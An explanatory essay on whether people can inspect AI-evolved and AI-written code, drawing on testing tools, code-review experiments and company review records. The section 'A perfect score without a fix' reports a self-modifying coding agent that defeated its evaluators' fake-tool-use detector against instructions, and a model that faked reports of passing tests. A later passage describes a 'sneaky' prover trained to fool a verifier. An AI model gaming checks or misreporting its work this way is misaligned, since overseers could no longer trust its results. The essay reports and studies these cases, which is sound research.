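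Human inspection worked here, since Zhou and colleagues first noticed these risks by reading the code. At the 400 lines an hour assumed earlier, even the longest version takes little more than an hour to read. But the researchers were looking for problems and had a short original to compare the code with. Someone who saw only the rising benchmark score would have had no reason to read the program.

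### Testing against the original

AIChilles, the tool that Zhou and colleagues built, uses the human-written program as a reference. It runs the original and the evolved program on the same workload, meaning the particular set of jobs to be done. It records a weakness if the evolved program does any of the following:

- crashes or returns an invalid result where the original succeeds
- takes longer than the original by more than a chosen factor
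- uses more memory than the original by more than a chosen factor
- gives a worse answer

None of these checks requires anyone to understand the evolved program. The hard part is finding workloads that reveal a difference. AIChilles uses a language model to work out which workloads are valid, and tests some of them on the original program. Separate AI agents then look for each type of weakness, because a single agent tended to keep proposing variations on a crash it had already found. The tool also counts how often each line of the evolved program runs, and prioritizes workloads that exercise the program in a new way.

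Zhou and colleagues applied the tool to the highest-scoring program from each combination of five tasks, three evolution frameworks and two language models. It found 49 weaknesses in these 30 programs: 25 in running time, 11 in memory, 7 in correctness and 6 in solution quality. It counted failures of the same type as one weakness if they came from the same function. Random testing and three other methods, given the same six hours, found fewer weaknesses of every type and none in solution quality.

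Of all these cases, this study comes closest to measuring how often evolved programs go wrong. All six model-placement programs had at least one weakness, while at least one program for another task had none that AIChilles could find. The tool searches for the workloads on which a program does worst, so the average of 1.6 weaknesses per program is not a failure rate for everyday use. The sample is also small, at five tasks.

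The faults that Zhou and colleagues describe in detail are ordinary. One program allocates copies of a large model's components, called experts, giving the most copies to the busiest. The original assigns one copy at a time, while the evolved version assigns them in batches of 20 from a list of the busiest experts. If there are only 8 experts, the list has 8 entries, and the program crashes when it tries to read a ninth. A programmer can see this at once if somebody points to the line, but finding the line is harder, particularly if new versions keep arriving.

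Comparing an evolved design with a reference requires a human-designed original, which Thompson's circuit didn't have. AIChilles also checks only four things, so it can miss other faults. For example, an evolved program that secretly copied data to another computer could pass if it stayed fast and accurate. Running the two programs reliably shows that a weakness exists, but the tool relies on a language model to explain the cause, and Zhou and colleagues found that the model sometimes described a related symptom instead.

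### What it costs to remove the weaknesses

Zhou and colleagues next tried to prevent these weaknesses, using one framework (AdaEvolve) and one language model. Warning the model about them in its instructions wasn't enough, and weaknesses of all four types still appeared across the tasks. The researchers then ran AIChilles on every candidate program during the search, deducted 100 points from any candidate that showed a weakness, and sent the details back to the model. The scores came out as follows:

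| Task | Human program | Evolved program | Evolved with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model placement | 21.89 | 26.25 | 21.89 |
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 2,832 |
| Balancing load between experts | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
| Reordering data for language models | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Sending data between clouds (lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

They calculated that, with the penalties, a gain of 49% in transaction scheduling shrank to 3.9% and a gain of 19% in model placement disappeared. Load balancing scored higher with the penalties than without them, so robustness doesn't always reduce performance.

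The large losses may be partly due to the strict penalty. A scheduler that runs slowly on a few unusual workloads lost as many points as one that crashes, though some operators would accept a slower scheduler in return for much better schedules. The final programs may also still have faults. AIChilles found no weaknesses in them, but it was also used to evaluate programs during the search, which could have favoured programs whose faults it tends to miss.

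Zhou and colleagues suggest treating each AI-generated change like a patch to ordinary software. A framework would alter one condition or one helper function at a time and test the result on difficult workloads before accepting it. Progress would be slower, but each change would be easier to explain, test and undo. Their comparison of frameworks offers some support, since Engram's programs had fewer weaknesses than those of the other two, and its transaction scheduler stayed closer to the original. But Engram also wrote the 456-line version of Prism. A long series of small, sensible changes could produce a program just as long, and people who had approved every change might still not understand how the changes work together.

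### A perfect score without a fix

The developers of the coding agent that deleted its evaluators' log markers published the change, so readers can see what a reviewer would have seen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the language model behind the agent tended to fabricate tool use when its input grew very long. In one example, it wrote a fake report listing six tests as passed.

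The agent's program added the markers to the record of every real tool call, so markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool call. The search ran for 150 rounds in an isolated environment, with scores from 0 to 2. Agent 96 reached 1.67 without cheating, after its lineage had tried measures such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Agent 114 reached the maximum of 2 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers and recorded the same information in a different format, although its instructions said to leave the markers alone. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the detector found nothing.

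The change covers a few dozen lines of plain Python, and one of its comments reads "Use structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer who knew what the markers were for could probably spot the trick within a minute, but to one who didn't, the change would look like routine tidying. The change is short and every line is easy to follow, so neither of the limits on inspection applies. But the reviewer needs to know how the evaluation works, and the changed code does not contain that information.

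The system keeps every agent together with the modification that produced it. Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, says in its post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that this record let researchers catch the trick quickly, and that more work is needed to prevent the model from cheating. The record helps only if somebody decides to check it. A perfect score after two modifications invites suspicion, but a trick that moved a score from 1.4 to 1.5 might not. Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the scoring code from the agents, because they found that agents gamed the score more often when they could read the code.

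*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* presents a mathematical model in which an agent with a slightly wrong target closes in on it just as fast as it would on the right one. Searching more widely speeds this up equally in both cases. Someone who sees only the score therefore cannot tell whether the target is right. Selection on real-world results eventually corrects the population, but the smaller the error in the target, the longer this takes.

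Other changes in the same project were useful and easy to understand. In the main experiment, agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace an exact piece of text, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The improvements remained when Zhang and colleagues switched to a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the best evolved agent solved 59.5% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent. Thompson's circuit, by contrast, performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

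### Designs that physicists had to work out

In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) ran a search for better ways to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space-time. The search started from mirrors and lasers and, unlike a language model writing code, had no human examples to imitate. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects these waves by sending laser light down two 4-kilometre arms and comparing the beams when they return.

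The program searched for designs using a grid of mirrors, beam splitters and light sources. The grid had up to several hundred numerical settings, and changing them let it represent a vast range of detectors. The program kept a pool of designs, chose the better ones more often, and adjusted their settings to increase sensitivity. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it had more than 50 designs that did better in simulation than a planned upgrade to LIGO, even after Krenn and colleagues had tuned the upgrade for the same purpose.

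In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, the physicist Rana Adhikari calls the program's early designs "really not comprehensible by people". He and his colleagues needed months to understand what the program was doing. One trick was to circulate the light through an extra three-kilometre ring before measuring it. This probably relies on a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

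Much of the work was simplification, similar to what Thompson had done with his cells. A program set each mirror or beam splitter to let through as much or as little light as possible, and kept the new setting if sensitivity hardly changed. Krenn and colleagues then simplified three designs further by hand and explained how they work. They gave up half the sensitivity of the design they found least intuitive to get a simpler layout. They also published the other designs, which only the program has simplified.

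This work also exposed faults. The search had not accounted for noise from heat, and when Krenn and colleagues calculated it for the simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short light paths. They optimised the designs again with a minimum length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres. They had also found that if the simulator tested sensitivity at too few frequencies, the search produced designs that were sensitive at those frequencies but not between them, so they tested at 100 frequencies.

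Better design programs don't always produce more obscure designs. Krenn's earlier program, MELVIN, designs quantum physics experiments, and he and his colleagues needed days or even weeks to understand its results. According to Scientific American, its successor THESEUS is orders of magnitude faster, yet they can understand its output almost immediately. People's ability to understand a design can apparently depend more on how the program represents it than on how powerful the program is.

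Experts can also be wrong to distrust a design. Krenn's student Soren Arlt used a later program to look for a new way of entangling two particles that have never interacted (entangled particles share a single quantum state). The result looked nothing like the standard experiment from the 1990s. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta Magazine. His team analysed the design mathematically, without relying on the program that had produced it, and found that it should work. In December 2024 a group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that it had built the experiment and that it worked.

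## Experiments on how well people check complex work

The engineers and physicists in those cases knew they were examining something strange, and some spent months on it. Most inspectors have perhaps half an hour to check a change that looks routine. Researchers measure how well people do under those conditions by planting faults in a piece of work and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Planted faults in short programs

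For *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues gave 150 people, most of them software engineers, a 160-line change to a program that registers website users. The change contained two security flaws. If the database returned an error, the program wrote the user's email address and password details to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

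Of the 33 reviewers who received no special instructions, one found the logging flaw and seven noticed MD5. Braz and colleagues told the other 117 to look for security problems, and 46% of them found the logging flaw and 62% noticed MD5. They describe this as an eightfold improvement, but that figure compares odds. The share of flaws found rose from 12% to 54%, which is about four and a half times as high.

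People can evidently approve a dangerous artifact that is well within their ability to understand. Neither the volume limit nor the depth limit explains these misses, since the change takes 24 minutes to read at 400 lines an hour, and two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws. Reviewers who missed the flaws mostly said that they had been looking at other things, had overlooked the line, or didn't know enough about security. One assumed that somebody else would do a security assessment.

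Telling reviewers what to look for is an easy remedy, but it works only if somebody knows what kind of danger to expect. A reviewer looking for security flaws might still have approved the coding agent's deletion of its evaluators' log markers, which was a way of cheating on a test.

Reviewers who also had a checklist did about as well as those who had only the instruction, even though both checklists covered both flaws. Of the 117 reviewers, 35 had a list of 22 security questions and 41 had a list of seven, which Braz and colleagues had cut down to the questions relevant to this change. A question about weak encryption probably doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is weak.

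Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some may have found more simply because they flagged more.

Even a small increase in the size of the work seems to affect how well people check it. The experiment in *First Come First Served* (2022) varied the order of five files in a code change that contained two planted defects. According to *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers were more likely to find a defect in the files they inspected first. The designers thought a larger change might show a stronger effect, but feared that more participants would give up. Experiments of this kind therefore tend to use short programs, and provide little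 evidence of how people would cope with thousands of lines.

### When reviewers think AI wrote the code

Reviewers might look harder at code if they believe an AI system wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to test this on 32 practitioners. Each participant reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each file. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

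Participants' eyes rested longer on labelled code, by up to 60% for the more complex passages. But their eyes jumped about as far as on unlabelled code, and shorter jumps are a sign of closer reading. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they had applied the same criteria to both. Fourteen used the prompt printed in the label, and some of them treated it as a statement of what the code was supposed to do. Such a prompt could help an inspector, although evolved code may not have one.

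Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not count how many each participant found. In earlier work they cite, people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so the extra time may have helped.

In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. Language models had written all the patches. The researchers then told the participants, falsely, that a person had written one patch in each pair, and let them choose again. Most participants ignored this claim, but there was some tendency to switch to the supposedly human patch.

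Participants also favoured patches that made clear how they fixed the vulnerability. That preference is sensible, but it would also favour a wrong patch with a clear explanation. Iannone and colleagues measured which patch people preferred, and all the patches had already passed their tests. Neither of these 2026 experiments therefore shows whether people find more or fewer faults in AI-written code.

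### Whether transparency helps

In four experiments involving 3,800 people, seeing how a system works did not help people catch more of its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), who report the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had expected that it would.

Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some could see the formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only the price it produced. The formula had either two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose formulas and apartments so that the two-input and eight-input versions gave the same price in nearly every case. Any difference in what people did therefore came from how the formula looked.

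The most important test was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula priced it at $1.5 million, far too high, because the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting its prices, so in that sense they understood it best. But people who could see a formula gave estimates closer to the wrong price than people who couldn't. Those who saw the two-input formula estimated $1.48 million on average. The result was the same when 750 new participants did the task with prices closer to the American median.

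In the next experiment, however, the 1,000 participants had to estimate every price themselves before they saw the formula, and seeing it made no difference to whether they caught the mistake. In the last experiment, the harm from transparency disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible details may have overwhelmed people and kept them from noticing the odd apartment. In the first two experiments, people also had to guess the formula's answer before giving their own, and may have stayed close to that guess.

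The participants were members of the public who were paid a small fee to check single prices. A professional deciding whether to release the formula might notice that it adds the same amount for a third bathroom in a mansion as in a tiny flat. But a two-input formula is about as easy to understand as a system can be, and a more complex system has more details to get lost in. Inspectors would probably do better if they formed their own judgement before looking at how the system reached its answer.

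### Where future inspectors will come from

People learn to find faults partly by making mistakes and fixing them, and many programmers can now leave this to AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant on two tasks that used Trio, a Python library new to all of them. The participants had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

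The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27 and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was narrowest on questions about reading code and widest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors), which is the skill an inspector of AI-written code most needs. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI did better on debugging because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

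The results varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
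| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups were very small and participants chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with. Still, the people who relied on AI to check their code learned the least, so inspectors trained that way may also learn less.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar experiment with logic puzzles. Participants asked for more AI help when it cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once the experimenters took it away. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, which would explain part of the difference.

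If these effects last, fewer people will be able to inspect AI-written work while the amount of it grows. But both experiments measured short-term learning, and someone who scores badly on a quiz today may master the library next month. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns against concluding that AI is eroding learning at scale. Trials can measure learning only in small groups, while records of AI use cover many more people but don't show what they learn. The trials suggest that how much people learn depends on whether they or the AI do the thinking.

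Finding out who can still work unaided may be hard. In an early pilot of the Trio study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after stricter warnings. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would partly avoid this problem, because an examiner would question people in a meeting.

### AI critics and debates

AI systems can also help inspectors by pointing out faults. This is most useful when a fault is hard to find but easy to confirm, like the crash in the evolved load-balancing program. At the depth limit, though, a person can't tell whether a fault the AI reports is real.

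In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), researchers had ChatGPT review 179 code changes that people had already reviewed. It raised only 10% of the points that the human reviewers had made. It also raised many points that they had not, but only about 40% of these identified meaningful problems, so someone has to sort the useful points from the rest. Newer models may well do better.

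*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an open-source study by Lin and colleagues in which developers rejected most of the AI agents' review comments. The high rejection rate could mean that the comments were poor or that developers turned down good advice. Someone would have to check the comments independently to find out which.

Debate is a more elaborate version of the same idea. Two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope the model defending the correct answer can expose the weak step in its opponent's argument, so that the judge has to assess that step instead of the whole problem.

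*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarises the early experiments. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people did not make judges with limited time more accurate. But in 2023 Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with debate than with "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that models trained only to be persuasive could help non-expert judges, both human and AI.

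Most of these experiments used questions about a fictional story that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The debaters could support their claims with verified quotations, which is rarely possible in an argument about whether a program is safe. The judge also lacked information rather than ability, and could have answered without a debate after reading the story. Consultancy is also easy to beat because the adviser is wrong half the time. Other research has found only a limited benefit from debate compared with a judge deciding alone, possibly because the models had not been trained to debate.

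In 2026, Bodkin and colleagues reported progress with such methods in limited settings, but they knew of no documented case of a leading AI developer using them in production. They also knew of no research on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments from automated AI research.

### Training models to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues first trained a language model on school mathematics problems without this aim, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible.

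In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers gave people 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. People made nearly twice as many errors on heavily optimised solutions as on less heavily optimised ones.

Today's self-modifying agents may write readable code because language models learn from human writing. This model had also learned from human writing, but further training on correctness alone made its solutions hard to follow, even though the problems were still school mathematics.

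To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game, in which a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a much smaller one (the verifier) judges them:

1. Train the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. Tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Reward the helpful prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convince it.
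3. Add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training data.
4. Repeat until the sneaky prover can no longer fool the verifier.

The verifier gives each solution z to a problem x a score v(x, z) from 0 to 1. Ideally, the game would be both complete and sound. "Completeness" means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and that v(x, z) = 1 for it. "Soundness" means that v(x, z) = 0 for every incorrect solution that any prover of the same type could write. Real models only approximate this ideal, and Kirchner and colleagues tested soundness against only a few kinds of attack.

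By the end of training, the helpful prover solved more problems than the original model, and people could judge its solutions just as well. But its accuracy rose only about half as much as that of a model rewarded for correctness alone. If rewarding correctness alone had raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, for example, the helpful prover would have reached about 65%. Researchers call this loss the "legibility tax", and a developer in a competitive market might not accept it.

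The game also teaches the model to deceive people. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler with each round, and people caught fewer of them, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this test had design flaws. They suggest that sneaky solutions could help train AI critics.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding the legibility tax by training one model only to be correct, then training a separate "translator" to rewrite its solution in a form that is easy to check, without changing the answer. This should work well in mathematics, where a readable proof is convincing however the solver found the answer. Programs are harder, because checking a clear translation gives no protection if the computer runs the original. Operators could run the translated program instead, but it might be slower or less effective, in which case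 they would still be giving up performance to make the work easier to check.

### Why the experiments use easy problems

To score the participants in these experiments, researchers need to know the right answers. Braz and colleagues knew where the security flaws were because they had put them there, and the prover-verifier game needs a correct answer to every problem it trains on. This mostly confines the experiments to work that people can still understand. Even then, the supposedly correct answers can be wrong. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* reports a case, from an audit of programming problems, in which the reference program had the same defect as the program being checked.

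Researchers handicap people to imitate an inspector who can't understand the work. A 45-second time limit resembles the volume limit, and people could overcome it with more time. The judges in the debate experiments could have overcome their handicap by reading the story. Neither handicap reproduces the depth limit, where more time and information don't help. People would presumably do worse there than in these experiments, but nobody has measured how much worse.

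The nearest thing to a test of the depth limit used AI systems as both prover and verifier. Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier, measured by the computing power used in its initial training. The game worked when the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover also gave poor results. Better settings might have fixed both problems, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that some verifiers are too weak for the game to work with any settings. If the same is true of people, this kind of training would stop working once models are far enough ahead of them.

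Researchers could also study real faults after they come to light. Bodkin and colleagues describe Chan and colleagues' proposal that AI developers record how much human and automated review each known fault had received. Nobody would have to know about the faults in advance, and the reviewed work could be of any difficulty. But the record would include only faults that somebody eventually noticed, and people may never notice the faults in an artifact they can't understand.

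## Records of how much AI-written work people still read

Experiments measure how well reviewers can do, but not how much they read in everyday work. Bodkin and colleagues found no leading AI developer that publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what its AI systems produce. The available evidence comes from company statistics, staff remarks and the review records of public software projects.

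### What the companies report

Anthropic's Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure is probably a slight underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Bodkin and colleagues cite similar figures for Google, where AI writes 75% of new code and engineers then approve it, and for OpenAI, where its president, Greg Brockman, gave a figure of 80% in an interview. The companies may count AI-written code differently.

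The amount of code has grown too. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this overstates the gain in productivity, but a reviewer has to read the extra lines whether or not they are useful. If an engineer's daily output rose from 100 lines to 800, a colleague reading 400 lines an hour would need two hours to check it instead of 15 minutes. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Some of that is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read.

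AI systems also do much of the research. As of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this person doesn't have to understand the work. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. But someone can judge a result without reading the code that produced it.

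Outsiders can check little of this. The evaluation group METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

Some OpenAI staff say openly that they have mostly stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam thinks researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of models' work. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", says staff have no choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another has produced, although people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. These are individual opinions that Bodkin and colleagues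 chose to support an argument.

Most of these remarks suggest a shortage of time or interest, but one anecdote comes closer to the depth limit. In *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand*, Tangermann (2026) reports that OpenAI engineers showed Jordan Nanos, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, an AI-written kernel, a program that runs on a graphics processor. The engineers knew the hardware and the concepts well, but Nanos says they had no idea what the code did, even line by line. He wasn't worried, because the AI had tested the kernel and it ran correctly and fast. The story is second-hand, and it doesn't show whether the engineers could have understood the kernel after a week of study.

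### Review comments in public projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for better evidence in 2,135 public code repositories. Of these, 1,278 belonged to 179 prominent AI developers, and the other 857 were AI projects at 45 larger organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a change as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

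About 17% of the changes submitted in the last quarter carried traces, such as an agent's signature, showing that AI had helped write them. Bodkin and colleagues separated these changes from the rest. They also separated out 42 "fleet" accounts, which use automation to submit many changes and had each merged at least 300 in at least one quarter. The two middle rows below come from dividing the study's monthly totals.

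| | No AI traced, early 2024 | No AI traced, June 2026 | AI traced, June 2026 | Fleet accounts, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% | 20% |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 | 732 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, even for changes with no trace of AI. This was mostly because changes got longer. The average reviewed change grew by 65%, while the number of comments on it fell by only about a quarter. In June 2026, reviewers also made as many comments on an AI-assisted change as on any other, although AI-assisted changes were longer. Reviewers seem to give each change a roughly fixed amount of attention, so each line gets less as changes grow.

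The lower review rate for AI-assisted changes is less certain. It disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight each repository by its number of core contributors instead of its number of changes. This suggests that the gap comes from projects where a few people submit many changes.

The fleet accounts' share of merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, and the proportion of their changes that a person reviewed fell from about half to a fifth. But in the 332 repositories that stayed active throughout, a person still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, which means much of the fall came from repositories that were new or had been less active. Bodkin and colleagues did not check whether AI wrote the fleet accounts' changes, and some may be routine updates that nobody needs to read closely.

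Comment counts are a poor measure of understanding, because a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment, and one who approves a change without reading it can do the same. The line counts include tool-generated files and code copied from other projects, which reviewers reasonably skip. The group with no detected AI use must contain a lot of AI-written code, because some coding tools leave no trace.

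*The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) describes a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers classified 570 code review comments and found that only 14% concerned defects. The others included better approaches, background and team norms. A team could therefore lose many comments without missing many more bugs, but it would lose some of the conversations through which people come to understand each other's code, and a future inspector would need that understanding.

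### When an AI system does the reading

Bodkin and colleagues left out comments by AI reviewers, which have become common. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer based on Claude reads nearly every proposed change. Since it started, according to Osmani, the share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. In the public repositories, excluding the fleet accounts, people commented on specific lines in 20% to 26% of changes. This range and Anthropic's earlier 16% measure different things, but both suggest that human reviewers had nothing specific to say about most changes even without AI reviewers. People may also comment less because an AI reviewer has already made the point.

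Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of the automated reviewer's findings as wrong. That is far better than the ChatGPT reviews described earlier, though an engineer who accepts a finding without checking it won't mark it as wrong. Anthropic also calculated that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is useful because all of those bugs had got past the company's existing checks. But the sample leaves out the bugs that people caught, so it can't show that the tool could replace people.

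The tool leaves final approval to a person, but that person exercises little independent judgement if they rely on the tool's review. One participant in the planted-fault experiment missed flaws after assuming that someone else would check security, and an AI reviewer makes that assumption easier to make. The reviewer may also miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, expects people to become even less involved. He describes a series of steps in AI adoption and puts Anthropic at the third, where automatic reviews check the code and people intervene only in exceptional cases. At the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands run at once. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither step includes a check on whether anybody understands the result.

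### Whether somebody has to read every line

For now, the volume limit explains these records better than the depth limit does. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck as its staff produce more code. Many of its staff also think Claude's code is now about as good as their own, and Anthropic defines good code partly as code that another engineer can understand and build on. If they are right, people could follow most of the code they no longer read. The kernel may be an exception. It comes from a field where few people could follow the code to begin with and a small gain in speed is worth a lot.

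Osmani, who helps build a tool that writes code and admits he isn't neutral, questions whether unread code is a problem at all. He thinks a person must still be responsible for the decision to release each change, but that tests, automated review and a good record in production can often replace a careful reading. In his view, how quickly an industry can stop reading depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure the checks miss.

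This is sensible for a web page that a company can restore in minutes, but less reassuring for AI research. Bodkin and colleagues explain that a flaw in the code that trains a model can carry over into the model itself, where nobody may detect it and fixing it means training the model again. The owner of a change also has to decide how closely to read it before knowing what is in it, and a bad change can look routine, as the deletion of the log markers did.

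Bodkin and colleagues want the people responsible to understand the work, however they learn about it, so they don't insist on reading every line either. They therefore disagree with Osmani mainly about whether tests can replace that understanding, and the comment counts cannot settle this.

### Shavit's prediction

Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at MIT, expects people to stop being able to read AI-written code. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (October 2026), he argues that AI systems write readable code only because they learned from code that people wrote. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people, but after training on millions of games against themselves, they made moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects that models trained to optimise code will likewise use shortcuts that "work well and read terribly".

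Programs would then become what he calls "algorithmic objects", which people would test from the outside, as physicists study nature. People could still look inside at great expense, but might not learn much. AI tools would determine whether a program is correct and safe, and the AI system that wrote it could always explain or change it later.

The school mathematics experiment described earlier offers some support, since a model rewarded only for correct answers began to write solutions that people couldn't follow. But chess has an exact definition of winning, while tests cover only part of what people want from most software, so developers may keep code readable to find what the tests missed. Anthropic also expects Claude to write better code than its engineers within a year, by a standard that includes readability. Shavit gives no date for the change he predicts, and he welcomes it.

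If he is right, most code will reach the depth limit, and people will have to trust the AI tools that check it. Shavit compares this with trusting a colleague to write and test code. But a manager has other evidence about a colleague, and the checking tools may themselves be code that nobody can read.

### Examining the people instead of the code

Comprehension audits test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. Each audit covers one contribution, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training method, even if hundreds of AI agents worked on it. The audit examines the people who directed the work and accepted the results. No one person has to know everything, but for each important aspect, at least one of them must be able to answer questions about it.

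The auditors, ideally from outside the company, study the contribution without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes, so that the team has little time to cram. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors judge what the team understood when it approved the work, and give one of three grades:

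- **Pass:** the team understands every aspect examined at least adequately. The auditors may still suggest improvements.
- **Conditional pass:** the team has a gap in a less critical area, or has lost knowledge because somebody left. A manager must see that it fills the gap by a deadline.
- **Failure:** the team doesn't understand something important. The company must pause every release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team can show that it does.

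A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company must also withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no penalty from the audits, because people who fear punishment have a reason to hide what they don't know.

Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example of a team whose tool trains many versions of a model and passes the best-scoring one to other teams. The team explains the design well. When asked what happens if a training run stops early, the team leader says the tool leaves it out of the ranking, but the code actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first. Nobody present knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails, even though somebody had reviewed every change to the code.

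Auditors can examine only a sample. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits all miss them is (1 − f)ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or about 99%. The same formula gives the number of audits needed at other rates:

| Failure rate | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
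|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

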